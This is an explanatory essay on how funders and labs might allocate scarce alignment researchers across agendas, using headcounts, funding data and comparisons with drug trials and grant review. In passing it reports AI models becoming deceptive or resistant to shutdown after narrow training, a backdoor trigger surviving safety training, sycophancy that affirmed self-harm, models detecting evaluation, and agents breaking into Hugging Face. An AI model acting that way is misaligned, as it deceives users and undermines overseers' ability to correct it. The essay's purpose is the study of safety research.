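# How to allocate scarce alignment researchers across competing research agendas

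## The allocation problem in alignment research

Alignment research aims to make artificial intelligence (AI) systems reliably do what people intend. Few people are able to do it, and they disagree about which part of the problem matters most and which methods could solve it. The allocation problem is the question of how many of them should work on what. AI companies, funders, training programmes and the researchers themselves decide this through individual hires, grants and job applications.

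Researchers define alignment in several ways, not all of them compatible. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), a report with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, describes it as creating or modifying AI to meet intended behaviour, goals and values. The emphasis at present is on behaviour, because scientists still cannot say what coherent goals or values, if any, today's systems have. Even intended behaviour is hard to achieve. In an example from the report, training a chatbot to say things that users approve of can teach it to pander to each user's opinions, which its developers never wanted.

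### The main agendas

An agenda is a line of alignment research with its own problem, methods and theory of change, which is an account of how success would make AI safer. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* lists dozens of agendas and gives a theory of change, funders and critics for most of them. Its compilers spent about two hours on each entry and call themselves non-specialists in nearly all of the material, so the review is more useful for seeing which agendas exist than for judging their merits.

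Interpretability researchers study the inside of a model, the trained program at the core of an AI system, to find out what it computes and how. Some hope to reverse-engineer it fully enough to predict what it will do in untested situations, while others look for narrower signals, such as an internal trace of deception. Scalable oversight researchers look for ways to supervise AI on work that people cannot check unaided. One method is debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge, on the assumption that a true claim is easier to defend than a false one.

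Evaluation researchers measure what a model can do and what it tends to do, so that developers and regulators know which precautions it needs. Researchers in a related area deliberately produce misaligned behaviour in test models to learn what causes it and what removes it. They have found that further training on one narrow antisocial task can make a model deceptive or resistant to shutdown well outside that task. Researchers who work on character training try to give models stable traits such as honesty, often by writing out the desired values and rules and training the model on them. Agent foundations researchers look for mathematical and philosophical accounts of agency and goals, which someone might eventually use to design systems that stay safe even while they modify themselves. AI control researchers design procedures for getting useful work out of a model that may be working against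 its overseers, while catching sabotage.

These agendas rest on different assumptions about future AI. In Arb Research's interpretation, developers who improve models mainly by rewarding good outputs are betting that dangerous systems will resemble today's language models and that progress will be fairly smooth. Control researchers plan for the worst case, and agent foundations researchers have in mind systems far more capable than their designers. A result that seems decisive under one set of assumptions can seem irrelevant under another, so a funder cannot rank the agendas by their results to date alone.

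### Who decides where people work

AI companies allocate researchers most directly, by setting up teams and hiring for them. Google DeepMind has separate teams for interpretability and for "amplified oversight", its name for scalable oversight. Anthropic has teams for interpretability, character, control and stress-testing its own alignment methods. But managers do not fully control what researchers work on. Arb Research quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, as saying that researchers are "going to work on what they're going to work on".

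Outside the companies, much of the money comes from a handful of philanthropic funders, including Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and from government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute. Funders shape the field through the proposals they invite as well as those they accept. One Open Philanthropy call offered $40 million across 21 research areas, and anyone with an idea outside those areas had to seek funding elsewhere. Fellowships fund new researchers to train under a mentor for some months. Fellows usually start on their mentor's agenda, so the choice of mentors does much to determine what they first work on. After that, researchers choose among the jobs on offer for reasons that include pay, colleagues and access to computing power, as well as their own view of what will work.

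No one plans how researchers are allocated across the whole field. Gavin Leech, introducing the first edition of the same annual review in 2023, called the field "uncoordinated" and complained that it had almost no common knowledge of what people were working on or had abandoned. He pointed out that nobody can optimise an allocation without knowing the current one. That knowledge also goes out of date quickly, as the active agendas had changed completely in his first five years in the field.

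### Five concepts and one example

Suppose there are four researchers and two agendas. Agenda A is interpretability aimed at detecting deception, and agenda B is debate. Three of the researchers already work on A, which gives it a 25 percent chance of producing a method that works. Nobody works on B. The fourth researcher could raise A's chance to 28 percent or, alone on B, give B a chance of 6 percent. (The numbers are invented, and in real life nobody knows them.)

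The *marginal return* is how much one more researcher adds to an agenda's chance of success. Here it is 3 percentage points for A and 6 for B. Agenda A is much more promising than B, but the fourth researcher should still seriously consider B, because someone is already doing the most obvious work on A.

A *portfolio* is the set of agendas pursued at one time, judged as a whole. If either method would be enough and the two succeed or fail independently, putting three people on A and one on B gives a chance of 1 − (0.75 × 0.94), or 29.5 percent, that at least one method works, compared with 28 percent for putting all four on A. The person on B adds 4.5 points rather than 6, because in a quarter of the cases where B works, A would have worked anyway.

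That sum is correct only if the agendas succeed or fail independently. Agendas that share an assumption tend to fail together, which is called *correlated failure*. Suppose that interpretability and debate would both fail if AI capabilities increased suddenly, and, in the extreme case, that debate works only if interpretability does too. The fourth researcher would then add nothing by working on debate and should work on interpretability after all.

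In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) show how much the risk from combining safety techniques depends on whether they fail together. A single technique that fails one time in a hundred leaves a risk of 1 percent. Ten techniques that each fail one time in ten, independently, all fail together once in ten billion. If their failures coincide perfectly, the risk is 10 percent, ten times that of the single technique. Dung and Mai compare seven alignment techniques against seven conditions that might defeat them, and tentatively conclude that the techniques share many of these weaknesses, though with notable variation. Their comparison is theoretical, but they can point to at least one experiment, in which Evan Hubinger and colleagues (2024) gave a model a hidden trigger for bad behaviour and three standard training methods, used together, failed to remove it.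 Dung and Mai infer that research should often favour a technique with unusual weaknesses over a more reliable one that fails when the others do.

*Option value* is the value of being able to continue, expand or stop after learning more. Having one person work on debate for a year preserves the code and know-how. If interpretability then disappoints, the other three can join an existing debate project, and if debate disappoints, one person's year has been lost. Dung and Mai make a similar case for holding some methods in reserve. If AI systems turn out to resist being shut down, having a training method ready that makes such resistance less likely would help a great deal, even if no one had needed it before.

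*Herding* is choosing an agenda because others chose it, beyond what one's own evidence supports. Suppose a researcher who has read the literature slightly prefers debate, but joins interpretability because three able people already work on it. That is reasonable if the three decided separately, since three independent judgements outweigh one. If two of them followed the first, the newcomer is deferring to a single opinion. An outsider can't distinguish these cases by headcount. Convenience can also concentrate researchers on one agenda. In 2023, Gavin Leech suspected, with low confidence, that the most detailed kind of interpretability already had its share of people, though he granted that it was an excellent way into the field, with plenty of ready-made projects.

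### How drug developers and science funders choose

Drug companies and science funders have faced versions of this problem for decades, and they have left records. A drug begins in the laboratory, where scientists search for or create promising compounds. They then test these in further laboratory work and in animals, as Pew's *From Lab Bench to Bedside* (2014) explains, to establish whether a compound is safe enough to try in people. In the United States the developer takes those results to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which has 30 days to allow human trials or halt them. Three phases of trials follow. The sizes, lengths and purposes below come from the FDA's *Step 3*, a public guide to clinical research, and the pass rates from data for 2014 to 2023 in Norstella's *Why are clinical development success rates falling?*

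| Phase | Participants | Length | What developers want to know | Share of drugs that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 to 100 | Several months | Which doses people tolerate, and with what side effects | 47% |
| 2 | Up to several hundred patients | Several months to 2 years | Whether there are signs that it works, and more about safety | 28% |
| 3 | 300 to 3,000 patients | 1 to 4 years | Whether it benefits a specific group of patients | 55% |

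A developer whose drug passes phase 3 applies for approval, normally with results from two large controlled trials, and 92 percent of applications eventually succeed. Multiplying that rate by the success rates for the three phases gives a 6.7 percent chance that a drug entering phase 1 reaches the market. The rates vary with the period and the method of counting. According to the FDA's guide, about 70 percent of drugs pass phase 1. *Challenges of Psychiatry Drug Development and the Role of Human Pharmacology Models* cites an analysis of 2006 to 2015 that put the overall chance at 9.6 percent. Phase 2 was also the hardest step in that analysis.

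The order of the phases also helps developers allocate money. They spend a little on each of many early candidates and much more on the few that advance, and if a drug fails in phase 2, they avoid the cost of phase 3. Drug development also suffers from crowding. Norstella reports that companies drop many drugs that are neither the first nor the best of their kind, because such drugs may struggle to earn back the investment.

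A science funder typically announces a call for proposals and asks other specialists to score the ones it receives. A panel debates the scores and ranks the proposals, and the funder pays for them from the top of the list until the money runs out. Some funders instead give a programme manager a budget and let that person choose. Either way, the funder decides before the work is done, based on a plan and the applicant's record, and seldom learns what the rejected proposals would have achieved.

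### Where the comparison is weak

Alignment research has no agreed final test comparable to a phase 3 trial, which more or less settles whether a treatment leaves patients better off. The worst behaviour that testers find in an AI model is only a lower limit on how badly it could behave, and Casper and Mindermann judge that current tests cannot rule out a given harmful behaviour. In April 2025, OpenAI's own tests reportedly failed to detect that a version of GPT-4o had become so eager to please that it affirmed unhealthy behaviour in some users, including self-harm. Some models now also show signs of recognising when they are being evaluated, which makes good results harder to trust. And the systems that worry researchers most do not exist yet. As a result, nobody can calculate what share of alignment agendas succeed or how often promising early results hold up.

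Alignment may also face a deadline. An alignment method may help no one if it arrives after the AI systems that needed it, whereas a drug that arrives five years late still helps later patients. Arb Research collected the dates that company leaders had given by late 2025. Leaders of three large companies gave dates from mid-2027 to 2035 for full automation of AI research, and the date from a fourth company was 2030 at the latest for superintelligence. The three drug trial phases take more than six years if each runs at its longest and they follow one another. An alignment programme that started now at that pace would finish in 2033, after all but the latest of those dates. The leaders may be wrong, and they have reasons to sound confident, but even a modest chance that they are right makes it riskier to wait for one result before starting the next piece of work.

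Several alignment agendas may have to succeed together, whereas a drug usually succeeds or fails by itself. Supporters of debate, for example, consider better human supervision, explanations that match a model's real reasoning, and deliberate attempts to provoke failures all necessary but probably not sufficient. This changes the calculation for the four researchers. If a safe system needs both interpretability and debate, assigning three researchers to one and one to the other gives a 1.5 percent chance of success (0.25 × 0.06), while assigning all four to interpretability gives none. The agendas must also be compatible. Dung and Mai note that training on human feedback combines easily with interpretability-based methods in the way companies build models today, while debate is based on the assumption that a system acquires its abilities and its alignment in the same process.

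Lastly, most of the benefits go to people who don't pay for the research. A company that develops a drug can patent it and charge for it. A company that finds a way to prevent an AI disaster also protects its competitors and the public, but collects only a small part of the value. Casper and Mindermann accordingly treat much of this research as a shared interest, like the safety information that Boeing and Airbus exchange, and observe that investment in AI capabilities continues to outpace investment in safety. Basic science has the same problem, so the experience of science funders is the better guide here. The gap between private and public benefit is also wider for some agendas than for others. Customers will pay for an AI agent that does not delete their files, and most of the industry funds work on nudging models towards better outputs. But Arb Research name only philanthropic and government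 funders for the learning-theoretic agenda, which attempts to build a mathematical theory of what it means for two agents to be aligned. Salaries and vacancies therefore reflect what companies can use, and someone deciding where the next researcher should go has to work out separately what would make AI safer.

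## Take stock of where alignment researchers work now

Nobody keeps a register of alignment researchers, so anyone who wants to know whether an agenda is crowded has to count them. The usual method is to list the organisations, estimate how many people at each do alignment research, and assign those people to agendas. Researchers are usually counted in full-time equivalents (FTEs), so two people who each spend half their working week on alignment count as one FTE.

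### A headcount from staff pages

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), a forum post, estimates how many people do technical AI safety research at 70 organisations. This field is somewhat wider than alignment because it includes work such as protecting models against attack. Each estimate is what the post calls an "intuitive guess", based on the organisation's staff page, LinkedIn and recent output. For the large companies, the author relied on published agendas and papers, and tried to include only teams that work on safety full time.

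The post estimates that there were about 600 technical FTEs in 2025, compared with about 300 in an earlier estimate for 2022. Another 500 or so people worked on policy, governance and advocacy. The post's text gives 604 technical FTEs at active groups, or 629 including three groups that have closed. The rows of its table add up to the same figures, but the table's printed total is 645. Every row is a guess, so the difference of 16 hardly matters.

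Adding up the rows for active groups by category gives these shares:

| Category | FTEs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Miscellaneous | 190 | 31% |
| Interpretability | 122 | 20% |
| Evaluations | 100 | 17% |
| Language model safety | 82 | 14% |
| Reinforcement learning safety | 29 | 5% |
| AI security | 21 | 3% |
| AI control | 11 | 2% |
| Multi-agent alignment | 11 | 2% |
| Interdisciplinary | 10 | 2% |
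| Agent foundations | 8 | 1% |
| Seven smaller categories | 20 | 3% |

The post's text names language model safety as one of the three largest categories, but by FTEs the rows put evaluations ahead of it.

The largest category, "miscellaneous", is also the least informative. It covers groups whose work spans several areas, and it includes both scalable oversight and research on jailbreaks, the tricks that get a model to ignore its safety training. Someone deciding whether the next researcher should work on debate would find no row for it. About a quarter of the category, 48 FTEs, belongs to MATS, Constellation and the London Initiative for AI Safety, which mainly train researchers or give them somewhere to work. Some of those 48 may not do research.

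Interpretability has about a fifth of the field on these figures, but that share depends heavily on how the author classified staff at Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The author counted all 40 people at Anthropic under interpretability, although several of the company's alignment teams do other work. Without those 40, the share would be about 14 percent. The author also counted Google DeepMind's 30 people under miscellaneous, although some of them work on interpretability. If all 70 people were counted under interpretability, the share would be 25 percent. A funder who thinks interpretability has enough people at 25 percent but too few at 14 can't use this table to decide whether it needs more.

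The figure of 100 FTEs for evaluations has the same weakness, since half of them are at the UK's AI Security Institute, which also has other interests. The figure of 11 for AI control leaves out control researchers at Anthropic, and 10 of the 11 are at Redwood Research.

Agent foundations is a clearer case, with 8 FTEs at Dovetail Research (5), CORAL (2) and Orthogonal (1). It had more than twice as many before 2024, when the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, with 10, left the list of technical groups. The institute is now listed as a non-technical advocacy group. Adding the 4 people in theoretical research, the one in provably safe AI and the one in brain-like AI safety would bring the total to 14, still under 3 percent. One more hire would raise the headcount in agent foundations by an eighth, compared with less than a hundredth in interpretability.

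### How many people the count misses

Several readers thought 600 was too low. One put Google DeepMind's safety team at more than 40, and another was surprised by how low the table's figures were for DeepMind and Anthropic. The author conceded that companies might have many employees who work on safety part of the time. The list also includes only one research group in China, at Peking University.

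The largest correction came from a reader who compared the two editions of the count. The 2022 edition put the number of technical researchers in 2016 below 50, while the new edition put it above 100. The reader argued that if the author keeps finding people who had already been in the field for years, the current count must also be missing people, perhaps 50 to 100 percent on top of those listed. The true figure for 2025 would then be between 900 and 1,200.

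Part of that revision comes from a change in method. In the old edition, the author assumed that every group began with one person and grew steadily. In the new one, each group has its present size from the year it was founded, so Google DeepMind appears with 30 safety researchers in 2010. That change raises the early figures but gives no information about who is missing from the current count. The author also added organisations, which supports the reader's argument, but nobody has worked out how much of the revision comes from each cause. A range of 600 to 1,200 seems fair, though the evidence for the top end is weak.

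Any undercount probably affects some agendas more than others, which would distort their shares. Readers mostly doubted the counts for companies, which put few people into agent foundations. Including the missing staff would therefore tend to reduce the smallest agendas' shares further.

The assumption of constant size also distorts the growth rate. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* gives 21 percent a year for technical FTEs, based on a curve fitted to 2010 to 2025. At that rate, the 604 FTEs of 2025 would have become about 730 by 2026. But the fitted curve starts too high and so rises too slowly, which means 21 percent is probably an underestimate. Doubling from 300 to 600 in three years requires annual growth of 26 percent. Even so, one reader estimated that the number of people working on AI capabilities was growing faster, by 30 to 40 percent a year.

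### Counting projects instead

Seventeen categories are too few for many decisions. A funder could take finer categories from Arb Research's review of the same year and the list of organisations from the headcount, then assign each organisation's teams to those categories.

Another method is to count projects. For *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships* (December 2026), Garg gathered the public lists of projects and mentors from four fellowships (MATS, SPAR, Pivotal and AI Safety Camp) and labelled each entry with its research themes to see which kinds of work mentors were training newcomers to do. A listed project is evidence that a mentor thinks the work is worth supervising now, so these lists should show a change of direction sooner than staff pages do.

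Shares of projects by research area can add up to more than 100 percent, because one project can have several tags. One of the 137 projects SPAR listed for spring 2026, on detecting the internal signs of deception in AI agents, was tagged alignment, AI control and mechanistic interpretability (the detailed, reverse-engineering kind). Suppose a list has ten projects, six tagged only interpretability and four tagged both interpretability and control. Counting tags gives interpretability 100 percent and control 40. Splitting each project equally between its tags gives 80 and 20, and only those figures can be compared with a headcount.

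Projects also represent different amounts of labour, since MATS fellows work full time and people on SPAR projects work part time. Some projects are not about alignment, such as one on SPAR's list about screening orders for synthetic DNA, a safeguard against biological weapons. And some agendas produce more projects that a beginner can finish in three months, which raises their share of the list regardless of their importance.

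### Applicants are plentiful and mentors are scarce

Plenty of people want to join the field, so a lack of applicants isn't what limits its growth. MATS received a record 2,368 applications for summer 2026 and accepted about 5 percent of applicants. Many other fellowships accept fewer than 3 percent. Part-time programmes are easier to enter, and about one in five people who applied for several SPAR projects in autumn 2025 got a place. A spring estimate put the number of people completing research fellowships in 2026 at 2,000 to 2,500, three to four times the size of the entire technical field as counted in 2025.

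Those fellows add less labour than the same number of full-time, year-round researchers would. According to MATS's *summer 2026* page, the main programme lasts 10 to 12 weeks, so a fellow who leaves at the end supplies about a fifth of an FTE for the year. If every fellowship were full time and that long, 2,000 to 2,500 fellows would supply roughly 400 to 600 FTEs. Many are part time, so the real figure is lower. Some people also appear on more than one programme's list. In a dataset of 647 alumni, *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* found that 139, or 21.5 percent, had done more than one fellowship. If each did exactly two, 2,500 completed fellowships would represent about 2,060 people. The overlap within a single year is presumably smaller.

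Many fellowships have accepted fewer people than they had room for, because either their standards or their supply of mentors limited intake before space did. Low acceptance rates therefore don't necessarily mean that the field needs more places. They also don't prove that everyone rejected was unsuitable, because staff with thousands of applications can spend only a short time on each, and even good selection methods predict performance only moderately well.

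Mentors are much harder to find than fellows. Suppose a mentor takes four fellows at a time, twice a year. Then 2,000 fellows need 250 mentors, about two in five of everyone in the 2025 headcount, including newcomers. Hiring managers interviewed for MATS also had too few experienced staff to supervise anyone, so they wanted people who could contribute without much supervision. Research managers, who keep projects on course and don't need to be outstanding researchers, are especially hard to hire. So a junior researcher may struggle to find a job even though people in the field complain of a talent shortage. Garg, for example, had been applying for research assistant posts in AI safety for some months, mostly without success.

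Beth Barnes, the founder of METR, a Berkeley non-profit that tests what AI models can do, told Business Insider in the summer of 2026 that METR could raise the money it needed but was limited by the supply of people. A Chinese report of the interview, 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), put METR's staff at 35 and its top advertised salary at $503,000. Barnes wanted a team many times larger. The 2025 headcount had given METR 31 FTEs, so it had apparently grown by only about an eighth in a year or so.

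Later that August, METR announced that it had raised around $71 million in commitments over six months. That would cover the top advertised salary for all 35 people for four years, before computing and other expenses. Barnes was describing the people METR was willing to hire, and an employer with lower standards, or more time to train newcomers, might have found more. But low pay is unlikely to explain a shortage at that salary.

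### Money in 2026

By the spring of 2026, AI safety funders had hundreds of millions of dollars a year to give and expected to have more than $1 billion a year soon. Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, estimated that 30 to 60 people worldwide were deciding how to spend it. At $1 billion, each would be responsible for about $17 million to $33 million a year, which supports Hazell's argument for more grantmakers. Grantmakers also look for founders and suggest new projects to them, which takes longer than judging applications. When grantmakers are short of time, obscure agendas that take a long time to understand are likely to suffer most.

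Assuming a researcher costs $500,000 a year, including computing and overheads, $1 billion would pay for 2,000 researchers for a year, over three times the 2025 headcount. Not all of the money will go to technical research, but even if it did, the field couldn't supply 2,000 more researchers of the kind METR is looking for.

Much larger sums may come from the wealth of AI companies. Olson's *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (2026) expected the stock market listings of Anthropic and OpenAI to create the world's largest charitable organisations. Anthropic promised 5 percent of its shares to a new public benefit fund. *From Carnegie to Claude* (2026), an October Agence France-Presse story in Asharq Al-Awsat, put that stake at about $100 billion, based on the $2 trillion valuation investors then had in mind. Anthropic listed in November, and its seven co-founders say they will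 give away 80 percent of their equity, according to KQED's *Anthropic's Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*.

Most of this money is not specifically for alignment. Stan reported in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (2026) that Alexander Berger, the head of Coefficient Giving, expected AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to all American philanthropy if both companies listed. Even 1 percent of that, $400 million a year, would be of the same order as everything AI safety funders were giving out in early 2026. Berger's figure is a projection, and nobody has committed the money.

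The new wealth also ties the field's income to the share prices of the companies it studies. Redwood Research runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, and OpenAI brought it in to help investigate after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. Stan points out that such independent scrutiny increasingly depends on the value of the companies being studied. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) asked what would happen if the leading AI companies lost, say, 80 percent of their value within two years, and suspected that major donors outside the companies were heavily invested in AI too. One commenter had an estimate of 10 percent from an AI model and would have guessed higher. Another thought the loss might matter less than it seems, because a dollar of safety funding would do much less good if AI had stalled. Even so, a research group that had just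 doubled its staff because of a pledge could be left without the money to pay them.

Evidence from 2026 suggests that established groups are shorter of experienced researchers than of money. Most of that evidence comes from employers and people who run training programmes, and it may not apply to an agenda that funders dislike or have never heard of. A group of two theorists may well be short of money. Funders can find out which a group lacks by asking what it would do with another $500,000 a year. If it can name the person it would hire, it lacks money. A group that would have to advertise without a candidate in mind lacks people, and will leave most of a larger grant unspent.

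### Making a usable count

A funder or research lead choosing among a few agendas can produce a better count of the researchers on them than the public counts. The count is accurate enough if its low and high estimates lead to the same choice.

1. Count FTEs of research time over a stated year, and leave out administrators and event staff. A fellow who works full time for 12 weeks counts as 0.23. Ask each group for its own figure, and use staff pages only where nobody answers.

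2. Write down the categories before counting, and make them as narrow as the decision requires. If the choice is between debate and interpretability, each needs its own row. Assign teams to agendas, never whole companies. Where a company won't say how its people divide, enter a low and a high figure.

3. Give each person a total of one, and split that between agendas if necessary. Check for fellows whom both the fellowship and the host organisation have counted, and for organisations that appear twice. An early version of the 2025 table had two rows for Apart Research, one with 10 FTEs and the other with 40, until a reader noticed.

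4. Record separately how many people in each agenda can supervise others, and how many more fellows or new hires they could take on. An agenda with 20 people and one free mentor can absorb fewer newcomers than an agenda with 8 people and three.

5. Date every row, and check the largest teams again before using the total. Ask what they are doing as well as how many they are, because a team can change its work and keep its name. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, described how Anthropic's interpretability team had moved over the past year from trying to understand models completely towards work that should help with safety within 18 months. A headcount by team name would show no change at all.

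## Judge how promising an agenda is

A headcount shows how crowded an agenda is, but not whether it deserves more people. To judge that, a funder or research lead has to estimate how much safer AI would become if the agenda went ahead. The estimate has four parts:

1. The chance that the agenda's central assumption holds. Debate, for example, helps only if a true claim is easier to defend than a false one.
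2. The chance that researchers produce a working method if the assumption holds.
3. The share of the total risk that a working method would remove.
4. The chance that the method is ready, and that developers adopt it, before the AI systems that need it arrive.

Multiplying the four estimates gives the expected share of risk that the agenda would remove. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an assessor gives debate a 50 percent chance that its assumption holds, a 20 percent chance of success and a 50 percent chance of arriving in time, and thinks it would remove a tenth of the risk. The product is 0.5 percent. If each estimate is typically wrong by a factor of two, and the errors are independent, the product is typically wrong by a factor of four. An assessor therefore can't reliably tell whether an agenda estimated at 1 percent is better than one estimated at 0.5 percent, but a gap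 between 0.5 and 10 percent probably reflects a real difference.

It still helps to keep the parts separate, because each depends on different evidence. An experiment with human judges can test the assumption behind debate, but it can't show when powerful AI will arrive. The third part is the easiest to exaggerate. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked experts about 24 AI risks. The experts expected pragmatic mitigations to make harms less severe, but still put the likelihood of catastrophic harm above 5 percent for every risk, and above 10 percent for several, including weapons and cyberattacks. The survey covers risks, not research agendas, but given these estimates, anyone who claims that a single agenda would remove most of the danger should explain how.

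### Why small gains in prediction matter

Drug developers have thought harder than most about how good such judgements are. *Predictive validity in drug discovery*, by Scannell, Bosley and colleagues, calls the methods they use to score candidate drugs decision tools. These include laboratory tests, animal experiments and the gut feeling of experienced scientists. A tool's *predictive validity* is how closely its scores track the outcome that matters, here how useful each candidate would be to patients. The usual measure is a correlation, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no better than chance.

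*When Quality Beats Quantity* (Scannell and Bosley, 2016) models the search for drugs mathematically. Each candidate drug has a true usefulness and a score from a predictive tool. Both follow a bell curve, and the correlation between them is the tool's predictive validity. Developers pursue candidates that score above one threshold, and a candidate is good if its true usefulness exceeds a second threshold. The model gives the proportion of pursued candidates that are good.

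Suppose one candidate in 1,000 is good and a company tests 10,000 of them. With a predictive validity of 0.4, a chosen candidate has about a 5 percent chance of being good. With 0.5, the chance is 10 percent. Scannell and colleagues calculate that the company would have to test about 40 times as many candidates to get the same improvement without a better tool. When good candidates are this rare, most high scores belong to bad candidates that scored well by chance, and testing more candidates also produces more of these.

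The history of antibiotics fits the model. In the early 1930s Gerhard Domagk tested a few hundred dyes, partly in infected mice, and found the first useful antibacterial drug of its kind. Around 2000 GlaxoSmithKline ran 67 screening campaigns of up to 500,000 compounds each and found nothing worth testing in a clinical trial. Its screens used isolated bacterial proteins, which lack the barriers and pumps that keep drugs out of living bacteria. Scannell and colleagues think this explains most of the difference, though they concede that GlaxoSmithKline wanted drugs that worked against many kinds of bacteria, and such drugs are harder to find.

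This result is weaker for alignment, which has dozens of agendas rather than thousands of candidates. In the same model with 20 agendas, two of which would succeed, raising predictive validity from 0.4 to 0.5 increases the chance that the top-ranked agenda would succeed from about 28 percent to 35 percent. Assessing about 60 agendas of the same average quality would have the same effect. That is a threefold increase rather than a fortyfold one, but a field of about 600 to 1,200 people would still find it very hard to triple its number of agendas.

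### A predictor that drug developers could check

If a variant of a gene makes a disease more or less likely, that is evidence that the gene helps cause the disease, and a drug that acts on the protein it encodes might treat it. In *Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success*, Minikel, Painter and colleagues (2024) tested whether such evidence predicts which drugs succeed. They collected 29,476 pairs of a drug target and a disease, and found genetic support for 7.3 percent of them. Among the pairs that reached human trials, those with genetic support were 2.6 times as likely to get from phase 1 to the market. The advantage was greatest in phases 2 and 3, where developers find out whether a drug works. It also varied between fields of medicine, and was 3.7 times for evidence from a catalogue of inherited disorders.

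Most of that genetic evidence emerged after the drug programmes had begun. *Mendelian randomization as a tool to inform drug development using human genetics* makes the same point about earlier studies of this kind, and notes that they leave it unclear how much genetic evidence helps a company choose targets in advance. The figure also depends on how one records the trials. Kostiuk, Igumnov and colleagues (2026), in *ct-validation*, reproduced a ratio of 2.63 with the original trial data, but got about 1.5 to 1.6 with a much broader table pooled from public sources. Part of the drop occurs because 36 percent of pairs in the broader table counted as successes, compared with 14 percent in the original data, which limits how many times higher one group's success rate can be than the other's.

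Most candidates can fail even when the predictor is good. Before 2020, large population studies had linked 217 genes to type 2 diabetes. Only one marketed drug targeted a gene from this group that was supported by such studies alone.

Nobody can calculate such a ratio for alignment agendas, but some agendas can be tested early in the way that genetic evidence tests a drug program. Genetic evidence is useful because it checks the central assumption, that this target matters in this disease, before a company pays for large trials. Similarly, researchers working on debate can give judges questions with known answers that the judges can't settle alone, and see whether debate leads them to the truth more often than advice from a single AI does. Such a test takes little effort, and a poor result would lower the first of the four estimates.

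### How well reviewers judge proposals

Most agendas will have to be judged on a written plan and the record of the people behind it, as science funders judge grant proposals. The evidence on whether funders do this well is mixed. Li and Agha (2015) studied grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and found that those with better review scores produced more publications, citations and patents. *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* reaches the opposite conclusion. Both studies could follow only funded proposals, nearly all of which had scored well, so differences between good scores may predict little even if reviewers can tell good proposals from bad ones.

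Reviewers seem better at finding bad proposals than at ranking good ones. According to *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding*, pairs of reviewers agreed on the funding decision for 81 to 82 percent of the poorer applications but only 33 to 35 percent of the top-scoring ones, and greater expertise made no difference.

Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018), in *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, copied NIH's procedure with 43 reviewers and 25 applications. An application's result seemed to depend more on who reviewed it than on the research in it. Discussion made reviewers agree more with their own panel, but not with other panels. *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review* (Carnes and Pier, 2017) reports agreement of 0.08 between individual reviewers, on a scale where 0.8 counts as reliable and 0 is what chance would produce.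 After discussion, agreement rose to 0.67 within a panel but was −0.05 between panels.

*Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent study, reports less bleak results from 134,991 reviews by four Norwegian funders. The reliability of a single review, meaning the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between applications, ranged from 0.18 to 0.29. Averaging several reviews improves reliability. If one review has reliability *r*, the average of *k* independent reviews has reliability *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*). By that formula, the funders, which used about four or five reviewers per application, would need between 8 and 14 to reach 0.75, a common standard for good reliability. Subject experts disagreed slightly more than panel members. Reviewers who were consistently harsh or lenient explained only 3 percent of the variation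 in disagreement, so retraining a few of them would not have reduced it much.

Low agreement isn't universal. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* reports very high agreement between the reviewers of a large European Union grant scheme, even before they met to discuss their scores. But funders should not assume their own reviewers agree as closely.

A score's reliability limits how well it can predict any outcome, because the correlation between them can be no higher than the square root of the reliability. If one reviewer's scores have a reliability of 0.2, that limit is about 0.45. Averaging the scores of five such reviewers raises it to about 0.75. The reviewers may still all be wrong in the same way, but getting four extra opinions takes little time compared with a year of work by several researchers. A funder judging agendas should collect the opinions separately,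 before any meeting, and use them mainly to rule out weak agendas, putting less trust in how they rank the best few.

### What experts say about alignment priorities

The most detailed ranking of research directions comes from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. For *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) invited 515 researchers to rate 105 areas of AI reliability and security between December 2024 and March 2025. Fifty-three replied, about half of them academics. Each chose the fields they knew and rated, from 1 to 5, their agreement with two statements about each area in those fields. The first was that solving the area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm (more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage). The second was that an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. The two average ratings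 were multiplied to give a "promise" score out of 25.

These are the results for some of the alignment areas, out of the 76 that had at least three ratings on each statement:

| Research area | Importance | Tractability | Promise | Rank | Raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight and monitoring of AI agents | 4.67 | 4.22 | 19.7 | 4 | 9 |
| Validating and applying interpretability methods | 4.38 | 4.00 | 17.5 | 13 | 7 to 8 |
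| Control mechanisms for untrusted models | 4.00 | 4.25 | 17.0 | 15 | 4 |
| Studying misalignment in simplified test models | 4.07 | 3.86 | 15.7 | 22 | 14 |
| Debate | 4.10 | 3.50 | 14.4 | 32 | 10 |
| Eliciting latent knowledge (getting a model to report what it knows) | 4.25 | 3.25 | 13.8 | 39 | 8 |
| Embedded agency (a topic in agent foundations) | 3.55 | 3.09 | 11.0 | 59 | 11 |
| Feature and circuit analysis (detailed interpretability) | 3.43 | 3.17 | 10.9 | 60 | 6 to 7 |

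Evaluation and monitoring did best, and machine learning theory came last. The top-ranked area was forecasting which new abilities appear as models grow, but only three people rated its importance, and all three gave it 5. If one of them had given it 3, the area would have come sixth.

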